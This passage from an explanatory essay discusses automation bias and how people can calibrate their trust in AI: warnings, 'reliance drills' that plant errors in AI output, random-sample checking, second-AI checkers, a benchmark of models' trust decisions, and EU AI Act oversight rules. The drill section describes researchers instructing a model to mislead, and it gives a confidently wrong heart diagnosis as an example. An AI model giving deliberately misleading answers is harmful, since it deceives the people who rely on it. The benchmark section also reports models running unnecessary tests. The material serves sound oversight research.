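The jar study also showed that effort can put people off good advice. People given implicit answers had to finish a calculation to get the AI's estimate. They moved towards helpful advice 67 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for people who were shown the estimate. Many apparently decided that the calculation wasn't worth doing.

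### General and specific warnings

A reminder to verify is easy to add, but other evidence is less encouraging than Bo's LSAT result. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Kıyak and colleagues in which a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, by Spearing and colleagues, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Bo's participants also saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

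More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, they detected errors better and relied on the system more appropriately across three kinds of task. If an airline told customers that its chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong, they would know to check those answers and could still trust the chatbot about baggage sizes. But someone has to find these weak points first and update the list when the model changes.

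### Practice with planted errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations test their staff by planting errors in AI output, much as many companies send their employees fake phishing emails. An investigator first decides what kind of mistake to plant and assesses the risk. During the drill, someone alters the AI's answers by hand or instructs the model to mislead. Afterwards, the investigator repairs any harm, explains the exercise to the staff and helps those who missed the error, first with a simple warning and then with a course if necessary.

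In one example, Hunter and colleagues ask a small OpenAI model about a patient whose heart sound suggests a hole between the upper chambers. The model usually answers correctly, but when they instruct it to mislead, it confidently attributes the sound to a narrowed valve. A medical student who knows the subject should notice the mistake.

Drills could help the hospital reviewer who sees a real error only once every 20 working days. If the hospital planted one error a day, it could find out within a month whether she was still reading the recommendations. She would also have a reason to keep reading, and would learn the correct answer whenever she missed a planted error.

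The drill as described has a serious flaw, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would pass. Hunter and colleagues recognise that people may overcorrect, but their pass mark depends only on catching mistakes. A fair test would also count how many correct recommendations people reject. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or staff would learn to spot only the kind of mistake that investigators invent.

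Some drills would be too dangerous or cause other harm. Hunter and colleagues would never plant an error in a working nuclear command system, and they suggest that doctors might need the power to suspend drills during emergencies. They also warn that staff may feel anxious about being tricked, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They offer no trial showing that drills improve judgement, but they outline experiments that could test whether drills are worth the money.

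Evidence on other kinds of training is limited. The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of AI training, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped somewhat. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research suggesting that prompts at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. Doctors who have learned about automation bias may not think of it when they are busy.

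### When outcomes arrive late or never

Planted errors give people quick feedback because the organisation already knows the right answer. Someone using an assistant at home may never learn whether its answers were right, so she needs some other kind of feedback.

One way to reduce misplaced trust is to check a random sample of answers thoroughly. If an assistant were wrong 10 per cent of the time, 30 randomly chosen answers would all be right only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). A person who checks 30 and finds no errors therefore has good evidence that the error rate is below 10 per cent. The sample has to be random, because people who check only what looks suspicious will learn little about errors that look convincing. It should also cover only one kind of question, because accuracy on recipes is little evidence of accuracy on pensions. This method can't rule out rare disasters,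 because it would take about 3,000 error-free checks to get equally good evidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Another substitute is to check the facts that advice depends on. A man who asks an assistant whether to move his pension can find out today whether it has the fees and tax rules right. If it doesn't, it doesn't deserve his trust on the larger question, but even with the facts right its advice may be bad, because it could have left out a risk or misjudged what he wants.

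Sampling mainly improves calibration. Checking the facts behind a particular answer can improve discrimination, but takes effort every time.

### A second AI as a checker

A second AI could do some of this checking. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a second model flags 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones. It will flag 40 wrong answers and about 48 right ones. The user can then check fewer than 90 answers instead of 1,000, and only about 1 per cent of the unflagged answers will be wrong. If the checker shares most of the assistant's weaknesses and catches only 20 per cent of its errors, about 4 per cent of the unflagged answers will be wrong, little better than the original 5 per cent.

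A checker also has to decide how much to trust the system it checks. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether language models make such decisions well. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, test it, help it or take over. They specified the odds and costs in each scenario, so they could calculate the best choice at each step.

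Seven models chose the best action between 81 and 99 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97 per cent of scenarios, while the weakest model did so in 57 per cent. In one group of scenarios, the most common problem was unnecessary testing. In 32 cases where the best choice was not to test the partner, Claude Sonnet 5 tested 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose to test even though a test cost 0.30 units and would reduce expected losses by only 0.046.

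Some models adjusted to evidence about a partner in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after the partner succeeded and to switch to one with performance incentives after the partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet bought too much protection in both cases, choosing the incentive contract after a success and a more expensive guarantee after a failure.

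In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. The models then corrected some mistakes but made others. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. Like Li's participants, the models didn't reliably make better decisions when they had better information about their partner.

These results don't show whether a model would notice that another model had invented a court case. The scenarios stated how reliable the partner was likely to be, whereas a real checker has to work that out and recognise false claims. Chu and Huang also cite research by Sun and colleagues in which language models, like people, trusted the same text more when it was labelled as human-written. A checker with this bias could accept an AI's mistakes because someone had labelled the text as human-written.

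### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes automation bias a legal concern. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced", as Hunter and colleagues quote the article. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

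None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A general assistant that someone asks about a painkiller at home will usually fall outside Article 14. Article 50 requires companies to let people know that they are dealing with AI, but that doesn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

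The main objection to Article 14 is that awareness alone doesn't change behaviour. Skitka's students and the pilots in the engine-fire test knew automated messages could be wrong, but mostly followed them anyway. If a provider can meet the requirement with a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, the evidence on general warnings suggests the requirement will achieve little.

Beyond awareness, the article requires that overseers be able to interpret and override the output. But people who can override a system may still do so rarely or on the wrong occasions. Regulators could instead ask providers to measure what overseers do, perhaps with drills that contain both planted errors and right answers.
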